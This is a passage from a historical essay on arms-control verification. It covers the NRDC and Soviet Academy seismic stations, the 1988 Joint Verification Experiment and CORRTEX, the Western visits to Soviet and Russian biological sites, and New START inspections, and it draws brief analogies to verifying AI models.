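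The team opened its first station on 9 July. The same day, the Soviet Communist Party's leadership endorsed the project in the CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) and told its propaganda department to publicise it. The orders included a newspaper interview with Evgeny Velikhov, the Academy's vice-president, and a television report from a station. This interest in publicity helps to explain why the Soviet Union was willing to accept more exposure than the United States was. In June, the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* had cited a report that Moscow had promised to admit the Americans even if Washington kept the Soviet scientists out.

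Pairs of American seismologists took turns living at the stations and working with Soviet colleagues. Their early equipment recorded an American test in Nevada on 17 July but missed two smaller ones, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Break With Secrecy, Let Foreigners View Main Nuclear Test Site*. For the permanent stations, Soviet crews drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep in granite, away from surface noise. The NRDC expected instruments in these holes to detect explosions of only a few tons at the test site.

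When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, it added a requirement that the stations' instruments be off during each test. A few days before each one, a military official flew to every station, and the teams shut down and sealed the instruments. The teams could restart them the day after the test, once an official had returned. Transport was so slow that the stations were off about half the time during the first weeks.

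Cochran thought the project could still succeed, because its aim was to detect secret tests and the NRDC now received advance notice of announced ones. The shutdowns also kept the exact size of Soviet explosions secret. But they would be a serious weakness in a permanent system, because a country could hide a small secret test while the nearest instruments were off. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* reported that in June 1987 the NRDC and the Academy agreed on five further stations, all more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site.

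### American conditions on Soviet visas

Soviet seismologists were supposed to do matching work in the United States. In September 1986 the NRDC invited five of them to help choose the sites around the Nevada Test Site. According to Cochran, the Reagan administration delayed its decision until after their planned departure, then restricted their visas. They could see the proposed sites only if they first went to the Nevada Test Site, watched a nuclear explosion and attended a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American government's preferred device for measuring large tests. Otherwise their stay was limited to seven days.

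Charles Redman, the State Department's spokesman, said the visitors could have seen the sites if they had come as official representatives of the Soviet government, because only governments could resolve issues so important to national security (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Experts to Visit U.S. in A-Test Monitoring Effort*, 1986). His account is compatible with Cochran's, since attending the demonstration would have made the visit official. The United States therefore did not refuse the visas, but it made access to the stations conditional.

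The Soviet side declined the invitation. Cochran criticized it, saying that the seismologists knew nothing about CORRTEX. He also thought Soviet officials did not want to reopen a signed treaty in exchange for its ratification. The seismologists came in November and stayed within the limits of their visas. At a meeting in La Jolla, California, the two teams used slides, rock samples and geological maps to choose the three sites, two in Nevada and one in California.

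The American administration would let the Soviet seismologists visit three places about 70 miles from the test site only if they also visited the test site itself. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) explains this condition as an attempt to make the Soviet Union take up the administration's own proposal for verifying the 150-kiloton limit. The NRDC was a party to the dispute, but the condition supports its explanation, because an administration trying to protect secrets would be unlikely to insist on showing the seismologists the test site.

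Domestic politics may also have made the administration reluctant to help. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The NRDC said its project had influenced the vote by suggesting that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. Congress dropped the measure shortly before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland in October.

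Velikhov tried to separate the technical question from the visas. In February 1987 he held a workshop in Moscow on measuring explosions, where Soviet experts presented papers on CORRTEX. He invited specialists from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, but they did not attend. He then offered to continue the discussion at a time and place of their choosing. The administration still kept the same conditions for three seismologists whom the NRDC had invited to work in the United States for two months. This suggests that it cared more about getting the Soviet government to negotiate officially than about having Soviet experts discuss CORRTEX, which Velikhov had already offered.

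The restrictions ended in April 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada* reported that a State Department decision had let Soviet Academy scientists do field work in Nevada for the first time. Later that month, the Soviet and American teams took recordings as ten one-ton charges exploded simultaneously in the Nevada desert. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* reported that a station 260 miles away detected the blast, but one 430 miles away did not. A ban covering very small tests would therefore need a fairly dense network of stations.

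### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit. Its evidence came from distant seismic stations, which measure the magnitude of a tremor. To convert magnitude *m* into yield *Y*, the size of the explosion in kilotons, seismologists use a relationship of this form:

*m* = *A* + *B* log₁₀ *Y*

In the formula magnitude = *A* + *B* log₁₀(yield), *A* and *B* depend partly on the rock. The upper mantle under the Soviet test site weakens seismic waves less than the mantle under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion produced a larger signal at a distant station than an American explosion of the same size. Analysts who used the Nevada relationship without enough correction overestimated Soviet yields. For example, if *B* were 0.75 and analysts left out a magnitude correction of 0.2, they would overestimate the yield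 by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A lawful 100-kiloton test would then look like a 185-kiloton test.

The NRDC's stations could be used to measure the correction. A wave travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan weakens as much as one travelling the other way. Since the American government knew the yields of its own tests, it could compare them with the signals recorded in Kazakhstan and calculate how much the route weakened the waves. Cochran reported that preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance. He was campaigning for a ban, but the government could use the yields to check his conclusion.

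American officials preferred CORRTEX, short for "continuous reflectometry for radius versus time". Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it. Electrical pulses sent down the cable reflect from the crushed end, and their return times show how far the shock has travelled. A larger explosion drives the shock outward faster. In a common approximation, the radius *R* of the shock at time *t* is

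*R* = *aY*^((1−*b*)/3) *t*^*b*

where *a* and *b* depend on the rock. If *b* is about 0.5, the radius at a given moment varies with the sixth root of the yield, so a 5% error in the radius produces an error of about 34% in the yield.

The Soviets objected that CORRTEX's accuracy depended on the visitors knowing exactly where the host had placed the bomb and what the surrounding rock was like. A host that intended to cheat might mislead them. Cochran said the error could reach a factor of two or more if the visitors did not know these things well. CORRTEX also worked poorly below about 75 kilotons, because the cable would have to be too close to the bomb.

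| Point of comparison | Distant seismic measurement | CORRTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Location of instruments | Usually 3,000 to 10,000 km away | In a hole close to the bomb |
| Main source of error | Differences in the rock along the wave's route | Wrong positions or rock properties |
| Access to the test site | Unnecessary, though data from the host improve accuracy | Essential for every measurement |
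| Unannounced tests | Can detect many of them | Cannot detect them |

The two methods therefore suited different agreements. CORRTEX could measure a large explosion that the host had announced, but verifying a ban on all tests required a way to detect unannounced explosions.

### The explosions of 1988

By September 1987 US Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had agreed in principle to try the methods together. They had not yet agreed on which method to use, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. In December the two governments agreed on the outline of what became the Joint Verification Experiment. Each side would measure at least one explosion of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site and could use its preferred methods.

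Delegations then visited the two test sites. The Los Angeles Times' *May Set Precedent on Verification* reported that Robert Barker, the chief American negotiator, led 20 people on a five-day tour of Semipalatinsk in January 1988 and said afterwards that the Soviet Union had fully met its obligations. A Soviet delegation went to Nevada later that month. American specialists began working at Semipalatinsk in April, before the governments signed the detailed agreement in Moscow at the end of May.

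JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), an American government collection of translated foreign reports, contains Soviet newspaper accounts of what followed. Soviet measuring equipment reached the United States by cargo plane on 14 June. At the end of June, each government gave the other data on five of its past tests, which helped both calibrate their seismic estimates. American equipment arrived at Semipalatinsk in July.

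Soviet specialists measured the first explosion at the test site in Nevada on 17 August. *Nevada A-Blast Set*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that 45 Soviet personnel were working there. A delegation of 46 American experts was at Semipalatinsk for the second explosion on 14 September. The Soviet team had placed the bomb 642 metres underground. The American sensors were in another hole, 10 to 15 metres away, and the recording equipment was in trailers a kilometre from the explosion. Both countries also measured the two explosions from seismic stations on their own territory.

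A cable so close to a nuclear bomb might pick up electrical signals that reveal something about the bomb's design. The National Archives lists US Energy Department records that include an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device", a memorandum on intrusiveness, documents on transferring data and a security briefing for both countries. The device was presumably meant to stop the cable from collecting more than was needed to measure the shock wave, a purpose similar to that of an information barrier.

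The exchange of data was also narrow. The two sides planned to exchange raw measurements soon after the second explosion and begin examining them together a month later in Geneva. They could compare yields without exchanging their weapon designs.

### Conflicting results and the 1990 protocol

TASS, the Soviet state news agency, citing *The New York Times*, said that both CORRTEX instruments had put the American explosion in Nevada above the treaty limit of 150 kilotons. The Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned. TASS presented this as evidence that the supposedly better method had indicated a treaty violation by its own inventors.

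One high reading is weak evidence that the United States broke the limit or that CORRTEX was useless. Suppose 95% of CORRTEX readings fall within a factor of 1.3 of the true yield, with errors equally likely in either direction. A test of 140 kilotons would produce a reading above 150 about 30% of the time. Two instruments measuring the same explosion may also share an error, for example if both depend on the same wrong description of the rock. The result does show that it is risky to treat a measurement slightly above a limit as proof of a violation, a problem that earlier American claims about Soviet tests also had.

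Each government nevertheless found support for its own method. On the day of the second explosion, before the joint analysis had begun, the White House said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Igor Palenykh, the Soviet negotiator, said that seismic measurement had to play the leading role but that the two sides should combine the methods.

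The final agreement was closer to Palenykh's position that the two methods should be combined. The governments signed a protocol on 1 June 1990. For tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, it let each side take measurements near the bomb, like those made with CORRTEX, and use seismic stations in the other country. For tests above 35 kilotons, inspectors could visit the site and examine the rock. The protocol also let the host examine the visitors' equipment. The Threshold Treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after the two countries signed it.

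### Why both governments opened their sites

Visitors to the experiment came only to measure the bomb's yield, which both sides knew roughly in advance. The host chose the bomb, so it could demonstrate the method without exposing its newest weapon. Rival states could similarly try out AI tests on a less sensitive model. They would learn whether the tests worked, but not how dangerous the host's best model was.

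In 1988 both governments accepted similar exposure, as each set off one explosion, received a team of almost the same size and released data on the same number of past tests. Matching visits made it easier for each government to justify opening a military site at home, but the Soviet Union had admitted the NRDC's seismologists in 1986 without getting equal access for its own seismologists. A government may accept an unequal arrangement when it expects to gain politically, particularly if the visitors stay well away from its most secret buildings.

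The measuring equipment was easier to control than access to an AI model would be, because technicians could inspect a cable and its recorder before an explosion. Inspecting an AI evaluator's equipment would not remove the risk of distillation.

The change depended on politics as well as technology. In April 1986 Reagan invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX, but Moscow did not accept. By the end of 1987 both governments wanted an agreement, and they let each other's specialists use much the same method. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, attributes the project to improved relations under Gorbachev. Soviet officials could describe the project as a step towards ending tests, and the Reagan administration as a way to verify tests that continued.

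In a Russian history of the NRDC project, Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) argue that the private scientists helped to end the deadlock in the talks. Their stations showed that Americans could work near Semipalatinsk without causing a security crisis. But the American government relaxed its visa rules only in April 1988, after the two governments had begun official visits. Official cooperation seems to have opened Nevada to the private scientists, rather than the reverse.

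### The charge that the experiment delayed a full ban

Supporters of a complete test ban suspected that American interest in CORRTEX was a way to avoid one. Cochran argued in 1987 that the administration was using doubts about Soviet compliance to draw Congress away from a ban. After the Nevada explosion, TASS similarly accused the Pentagon of fearing an end to testing. A contemporary report in Time said inspections were not essential to a ban, because seismic instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect most underground explosions.

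The limitations of CORRTEX support this criticism. Years of work on the device could improve confidence that countries were observing the 150-kiloton limit, but could not show whether a country was secretly testing much smaller bombs. Negotiators also spent those years on a treaty that still allowed large tests. However, the experiment helped to produce better seismic measurements, which were useful for either agreement.

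It is harder to show that the experiment caused the delay. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban before the experiment and would probably have kept opposing it without CORRTEX. The Soviet Union had also resumed testing in February 1987. The experiment may have given American officials a convenient answer to critics, but it removed their main objection to ratifying the 1974 treaty.

The delay reduced the protocol's practical value. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty came into force, so American inspectors never used their new rights to measure a Soviet explosion.

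## American, British and Russian visits to biological sites, 1991 to 1996

American and British inspectors entered four Soviet biological institutes less than three years after American specialists measured a nuclear explosion at Semipalatinsk. The nuclear experiment led to a protocol with agreed inspection rights, but the biological visits led to a long argument about which buildings to include. That process ended before Western inspectors had entered any Russian military laboratory.

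The inspectors wanted to know whether Moscow was obeying the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in which states agreed not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain's draft had provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed the provision. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that the Soviet military had advised signing the treaty because, without inspections, nobody would know what the military was doing.

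The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, shortly before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 sites. Some belonged to the Ministry of Defence and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made ordinary medical products. American and British teams visited seven sites.

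### The first visits

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, denied it existed, although Politburo papers show he knew about it. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to cover it up. Gorbachev nevertheless invited the Americans and British to visit Biopreparat.

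David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in all the visits, gives the fullest account of them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). The official reports were still classified when he published it, so readers cannot check his account against them. Kelly says the two sides first had to negotiate the length of the visits, the size of the team, vaccinations and the use of recording equipment. Soviet officials used the delay to clean up the institutes and prepare cover stories.

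The team of no more than 15 people, including interpreters and support staff, arrived in January 1991. At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some aerosol test chambers, where researchers spread microbes through the air as a fine mist. The two sides also argued over access to a chamber built to withstand explosions. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects.

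The visitors could not examine documents properly, and the two sides disagreed about taking samples. Without Pasechnik's information, the team would have had little to compare the hosts' explanations against. Kantajan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who had taken part on the Soviet side, later defected too and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

By late 1990 Soviet officials were asking for visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team visited a contractor that made vaccines for the American armed forces and three military sites that had worked on biological weapons before President Nixon ended the programme in 1969. One of these was Fort Detrick in Maryland, home of the main American biological defence institute. The team saw old storage bunkers, fermenters and derelict equipment for filling weapons, and claimed that the United States was keeping a production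 capacity in reserve. Kelly regarded the claim as an attempt to match the Western accusations. Russia, which took over the Soviet programme that December, never admitted Western inspectors to its own military biological sites.

### Russia's admissions and the Joint Statement

In January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, referred in a speech to "a lag in implementing" the convention. In April he issued a decree banning any work that violated it. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, whom Yeltsin had appointed to oversee compliance, said in September that remnants of the offensive programme had survived until 1991 and that Russia had stopped them completely in 1992. He denied that there had been any stockpiles.

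The armed forces rejected even this limited admission. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg 1996) reports that the General Staff directorate responsible for biological defence called the charges lies and said all weapons work had ended in 1975. The directorate was renamed but kept its staff, and its new head had run the Soviet programme since 1985. A second Biopreparat defector said research had continued after Yeltsin's decrees, although the production plants stood idle.

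In August 1992 the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concerned as Russia Balks on Germ Vow* reported that Russia had still not given the United States and Britain the evidence they wanted to show that the programme had ended. Senior officials from the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September and agreed a Joint Statement, which some writers call the Trilateral Agreement. The U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) contains the full text.

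Russia agreed to visits to "any non-military biological site at any time", with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and video recording, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. After the first visits in Russia, Russian inspectors would make comparable visits to American and British sites. The agreement lists the same inspection methods for military sites, but only for working groups to consider, and says any military visits would be reciprocal.

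In the September 1992 statement, Russia agreed only to discuss access to its military facilities, but later writers have overstated what it promised. Leitenberg's 2014 account says that Russia committed itself to opening the facilities, and Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls the statement a pledge of access. The two men wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme together and have good reasons to criticise Russia's conduct, but the statement's wording made it easy for Russian negotiators to delay without openly breaking a promise.

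It is also unclear how much access the Russian diplomats could have secured. Grigory Berdennikov, the deputy foreign minister who led their delegation, called Biopreparat one of the best-guarded secrets of the Soviet Union. At the end of 1992 his ministry still claimed to know nothing about Biopreparat's operations, and the Ministry of Defence controlled the laboratories that the Americans and British most wanted to see.

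### More visits in Russia

The first event under the Joint Statement was a Russian inquiry in November 1992 into Pasechnik's former institute. Yeltsin had ordered it after American and British complaints. Experts from both countries attended as observers, but they asked the questions while the Russian academics on the commission watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, though the observers thought the inquiry superficial.

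On 12 May 1993 the three governments agreed on detailed rules for visits, withdrawing some of what the Joint Statement had offered. The rules limited sampling and recording and let hosts protect sensitive items through managed access. Inspectors gave about 24 hours' notice and could visit four sites in a round. The hosts had to brief them and provide staff who were allowed to discuss past work.

The American and British teams went to Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993. In January 1994 they went to Omutninsk and returned to Obolensk. In Hansard (1994), the official parliamentary record, a British minister counted five Russian sites, but a later ministerial answer there gave four. The higher figure probably includes the November inquiry.

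The inspectors and the Russians had trouble agreeing on where a site ended. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that interested the inspectors, but the Russians defined each site by its legal identity, so a neighbouring building counted as a different site. They would open one only if the inspectors gave up another visit. A state could therefore have kept inspectors out of a suspicious workshop by registering it under another name.

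At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the teams found large production areas in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, and space for weapon-filling equipment. The safety precautions were stricter than the plants' current work required. Kelly considered this good evidence that the Soviet Union had violated the convention after 1975, but he acknowledged that the visits produced no "smoking gun". The buildings showed what the Soviet Union had prepared to make, but much less about Russia's intentions in 1994. In April 1994, American officials said that they had evidence of a continuing offensive programme, and that Yeltsin's orders had not reached the people doing the work.

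The visits had some practical effect. Obolensk destroyed or dismantled some of its equipment, and Berdsk and Omutninsk changed the use of some facilities. Kelly was not sure how much of this the inspections caused, because the Russian economy was collapsing and the institutes needed paying work.

### Russian inspectors at Pfizer and Evans Medical

When Russia's turn came, it chose private companies as well as government laboratories. In February 1994 its inspectors visited two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, at Vigo in Indiana and Groton in Connecticut, and then the US government's animal disease centre on Plum Island, New York. In March they spent four days at Evans Medical, a vaccine company in Liverpool.

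Russia had a plausible reason to ask about Vigo, where the United States had built a plant during the Second World War to grow anthrax and fill weapons. The plant had long been derelict, but nobody had paid to demolish it. Evans Medical had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the 1991 Gulf War, so the Russians suspected that the company might make anthrax.

Pfizer had not signed the Joint Statement and had commercial secrets to protect. It let the inspectors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thought the visits probably had not harmed the company's business, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. The visit to Evans Medical was easier. Advisers from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence helped the company prepare, and it showed the Russians that it was not making weapons.

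Private companies were involved because the closest American and British equivalents of Biopreparat, which belonged to the Russian state, were often private firms. When the three governments agreed on comparable visits, the American and British governments were therefore offering access to property they did not own.

From 1995 to 2001 states negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998) reports that the American drug industry's trade association wanted any inspection of a suspected violator to require approval from three-quarters of a governing council. The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and Kelly names the reaction to the Pfizer visits as one cause.

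The Pfizer visits were probably not the main reason the United States opposed intrusive inspections under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The US departments of defence, energy and commerce wanted less intrusive inspections, partly to protect military research. Japan, Russia and the United States all opposed random visits to declared sites. The Pfizer visits gave the pharmaceutical industry a real example to complain about, and the industry was a strong ally for officials who already disliked the protocol.

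If the United States promised China comparable access to AI models, it might have to persuade a private company to admit inspectors after they had chosen its site, as it did with Pfizer.

### Two readings of the same room

Inspectors and hosts often agreed on what a room contained but disagreed about its purpose. Essentially the same machines are used to grow microbes for weapons and to make vaccines, antibiotics, yogurt and beer. Tucker notes that a 50-litre fermenter could produce enough anthrax for an effective weapon within weeks, so a plant's small size does not rule out weapons work. Manufacturers of botulinum vaccine first produce a large amount of the toxin and disable it late in the process. The convention therefore bans work according to its purpose, which inspectors cannot see.

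| What the visitors saw | The host's explanation | The visitors' suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol test chambers in Leningrad | Agricultural projects | Tests of biological weapons |
| Sealed milling machines in Leningrad | Grinding salt | Grinding dried microbes into a fine powder |
| Bunkers, fermenters and filling lines at Pine Bluff, Arkansas | Remains of a programme that ended in 1969 | Production capacity held in reserve |
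| Pfizer's old plant at Vigo | Disused wartime equipment | Equipment that Pfizer was modernising |

In April 1994 state-controlled Radio Moscow said that Pfizer was producing biological weapons and had modernised its old equipment, and the newspaper *Izvestiya* made the same charges. Leitenberg called them mirror images of American and British charges about Russian laboratories. By 1995 Russian diplomats were claiming that American drug companies gave the US government a standby capacity to make weapons, and offered this as the reason for not opening Russia's military sites.

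The accusation had a long history. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas reports that the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in secret laboratories that the United States still had an offensive programme. In one version of this claim, the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to companies and universities.

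Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), summarising the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports that this false belief may have led them to greatly expand their anthrax programme. American agencies had encouraged the suspicion through a double agent, who for a time after 1969 told the Soviets that the American programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this deception did not influence the decision to violate the treaty.

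The accusations against the Soviet Union had stronger support than those against the United States. The Soviet Union had been running a vast illegal programme, which Pasechnik revealed and Yeltsin later admitted, while the equipment at Vigo was plainly from the 1940s. But inspectors could establish this only from the age of the machines, the testimony of staff and outside intelligence, because the room alone did not show its purpose. An inspector who found AI agents practising break-ins on a closed network would face a similar difficulty, because a company testing its model's defences and an army preparing an attack might both need such a network.

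### The talks on military sites

A single working group met in London from 26 to 28 April 1994 to discuss military sites and the other unresolved issues. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their past weapons programmes, and the Russians gave none in return. The group also worked on "Rules of the Road" that would have limited each future visit to two days, required both sides to agree on its objectives and let the host exclude parts of a site. Two years after the offer of unrestricted access, inspectors might have learned very little from a military visit under these rules.

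The group met again in Moscow that autumn, on 11 and 12 October by Kelly's account. Russia now gave a presentation on its offensive programme, but it fell far short of what the Americans and British expected. David Franz, an American colonel on the delegation, told the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that the diplomats were haggling over how many laboratories each side could visit, how many inspectors could come and what the host could cover up. He said they sent him and a Russian colonel, both scientists, to another room to settle a technical passage, and the two finished in twenty minutes.

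Franz thought that more scientists and less pressure on the Russians to confess would have helped both sides. He may be right about the technical rules, but the larger disagreement was over whether Russia would admit what its military laboratories had done, and the Russian colonel had no authority to settle that.

At a summit in May 1995, Russia agreed in principle to let inspectors into its military sites that August. This was a firmer commitment than the Joint Statement, but the visits had not taken place a year later. When the chief negotiators met in London in October 1995, they began a new dispute over sites that had been active before 1975. They also failed to agree on access to biological sites outside the three countries, including in other former Soviet republics.

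In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher. Christopher did not reply, and the process ended. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks. Kelly also holds Russia mainly responsible, but he adds that none of the three governments had the will to continue. The United States wanted other things from Russia in the mid-1990s and had a better chance of getting them.

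Russia's motives for keeping the laboratories closed remain uncertain. Officials who took part told Leitenberg that the Soviet military habitually assumed any American request was meant to hurt it. Opening the laboratories might also have revealed lawful defensive research or exposed officers who had lied to their own government. Leitenberg reluctantly concluded that members of the General Staff saw a strategic advantage in keeping the ability to make biological weapons.

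### Access since 1996

The civilian sites became much easier to enter once the visitors brought funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reports that more than 40 former Soviet biological centres joined cooperative projects with the United States after 1995, and that work at one centre often helped open others. According to Leitenberg, Western assistance gave outsiders good assurance that the Biopreparat and agricultural sites were doing legitimate work.

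That assurance is weak evidence about the military laboratories. Kelly placed Biopreparat at the edge of the weapons programme, as a supplier of expertise and a respectable front. In an invented example, an observer thinks it 50% likely that a secret programme survives. If such a programme had a 10% chance of leaving visible traces at the civilian sites, finding nothing there would lower the estimate only to about 47%. If it had an 80% chance of leaving traces at the military laboratories, finding nothing there would lower the estimate from 50% to about 17%. Russia could open dozens of civilian sites at little risk without settling whether a secret programme survived.

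In 2014 Leitenberg wrote that the three main Ministry of Defence laboratories remained closed to outsiders, and in 2016 Zilinskas wrote that they were as secret as they had been in Soviet times. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia withdrew its admission and took the official position that the Soviet Union had carried out only the defensive research that the convention allows. An inspector who asked about past weapons work would now first have to dispute Russia's official account.

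Russia still accuses the United States of hiding military work in laboratories that appear civilian. *The Outcome Report of the Parliamentary Commission* (2023), a Russian report on American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, has sections on the modernisation of former American weapons sites and on changing tactics in dual-use research. In a joint statement published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Russia and China object to more than 200 American biological laboratories abroad, which they say operate without transparency.

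Public evidence does not show whether Russia's military laboratories still work on weapons. In 2002 Kelly compared Russia with Iraq, because both had lied until defectors exposed them and both still refused to give a full account. He thought it only "remotely possible" that the two countries had ended their programmes. Iraq had in fact suspended its programme by then. The case against Russia is stronger, because defectors said work continued after Yeltsin banned it, but their information is more than 30 years old.

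## Inspections under the New START treaty, 2011 to 2026

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which came into force on 5 February 2011, gave the United States and Russia the right to count warheads at each other's nuclear bases. Russia allowed these inspections, though it kept Western inspectors out of its military biological laboratories. The inspections stopped in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

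The treaty limited each country to 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed.

### What inspectors could count

Each country could make 18 inspections a year, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed weapons, such as missiles in storage. An earlier treaty, START I, had allowed 28 short-notice inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the new inspections were fewer but covered more, because one Type One inspection covered work that had previously taken two.

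A Type One inspection began at short notice. The host declared the number of re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, on every deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and checked the number by eye. As a form of managed access, the host could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect sensitive information, as long as the inspectors could still count them (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*).

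The host could not know which missile the inspectors would choose. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and that inspectors chose missiles at random. Ten inspections would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation, and 30 inspections over three years would have about a 96% chance. If the share were only 2%, ten inspections would have about an 18% chance. The inspections were therefore much better at deterring a large violation than at finding a small one.

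Each country used its full quota of 18 inspections in the first year. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that when Russia announced an inspection, the United States would announce its own a day or so later. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*. Nine years of full quotas for both countries would come to 324, so they must have used almost all their visits before the inspections stopped.

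### The pause and the refusal

The two governments suspended inspections by agreement in March 2020 because of Covid-19. In 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the most it allowed. They continued to exchange data after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They had been discussing how to restart inspections since mid-2021 but could not agree. Schneider (2022) suggested in *Trust Without Verification* that the American government might in effect have given Russia a veto over restarting inspections.

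The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause and then announced an inspection. On 8 August Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt from inspection. The *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) gave Russia's reasons. Normal flights between the two countries had stopped, American allies had closed their airspace to the aircraft that carried Russian inspectors, and transit countries had tightened their visa rules. American inspectors faced none of these difficulties, so Russia said that resuming inspections would give the United States a one-sided advantage. The ministry also cited the risk of Covid-19 and promised to end the exemption once the two sides had solved these problems.

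The United States replied in the State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) that Russian inspectors had the necessary visas, that their aircraft had usable routes, and that they could also take commercial flights. Both accounts may be partly right, since the journey could have become harder without becoming impossible. Russia could have settled the question by announcing an inspection and seeing whether its team got through, but it had not announced one since 25 February 2020, according to the department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

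The argument about Covid-19 was weaker, because Russia had already used it in suspicious circumstances. In January 2022 Russia accepted a Latvian inspection near the Ukrainian border, under a European agreement on military transparency, and then cancelled it, citing the virus. On 24 February, the day it invaded Ukraine, Russia extended its pause on inspections, as the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) records.

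### The Cairo meeting and Russia's suspension

The treaty's body for such disputes was the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where officials from the two countries were supposed to meet at least twice a year. They planned to meet in Cairo from 29 November 2022 to discuss inspections, in their first session in a year. Russia called the meeting off between one and four days beforehand, depending on the account. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said "the decision was made at the political level", according to the Arms Control Association. He first called this a postponement, and later a cancellation.

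On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia had broken the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to hold the commission's meeting within 45 days of the requested date. It said it could not confirm that Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2022, but did not accuse Russia of exceeding it. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit.

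President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty but not withdrawing. His foreign ministry accused the United States of a material breach of the treaty and of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat". Russia also said that Ukraine, with American technical and intelligence help, had tried to strike bomber bases covered by the treaty. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that Russia called American requests to inspect such sites "insane" and "openly cynical".

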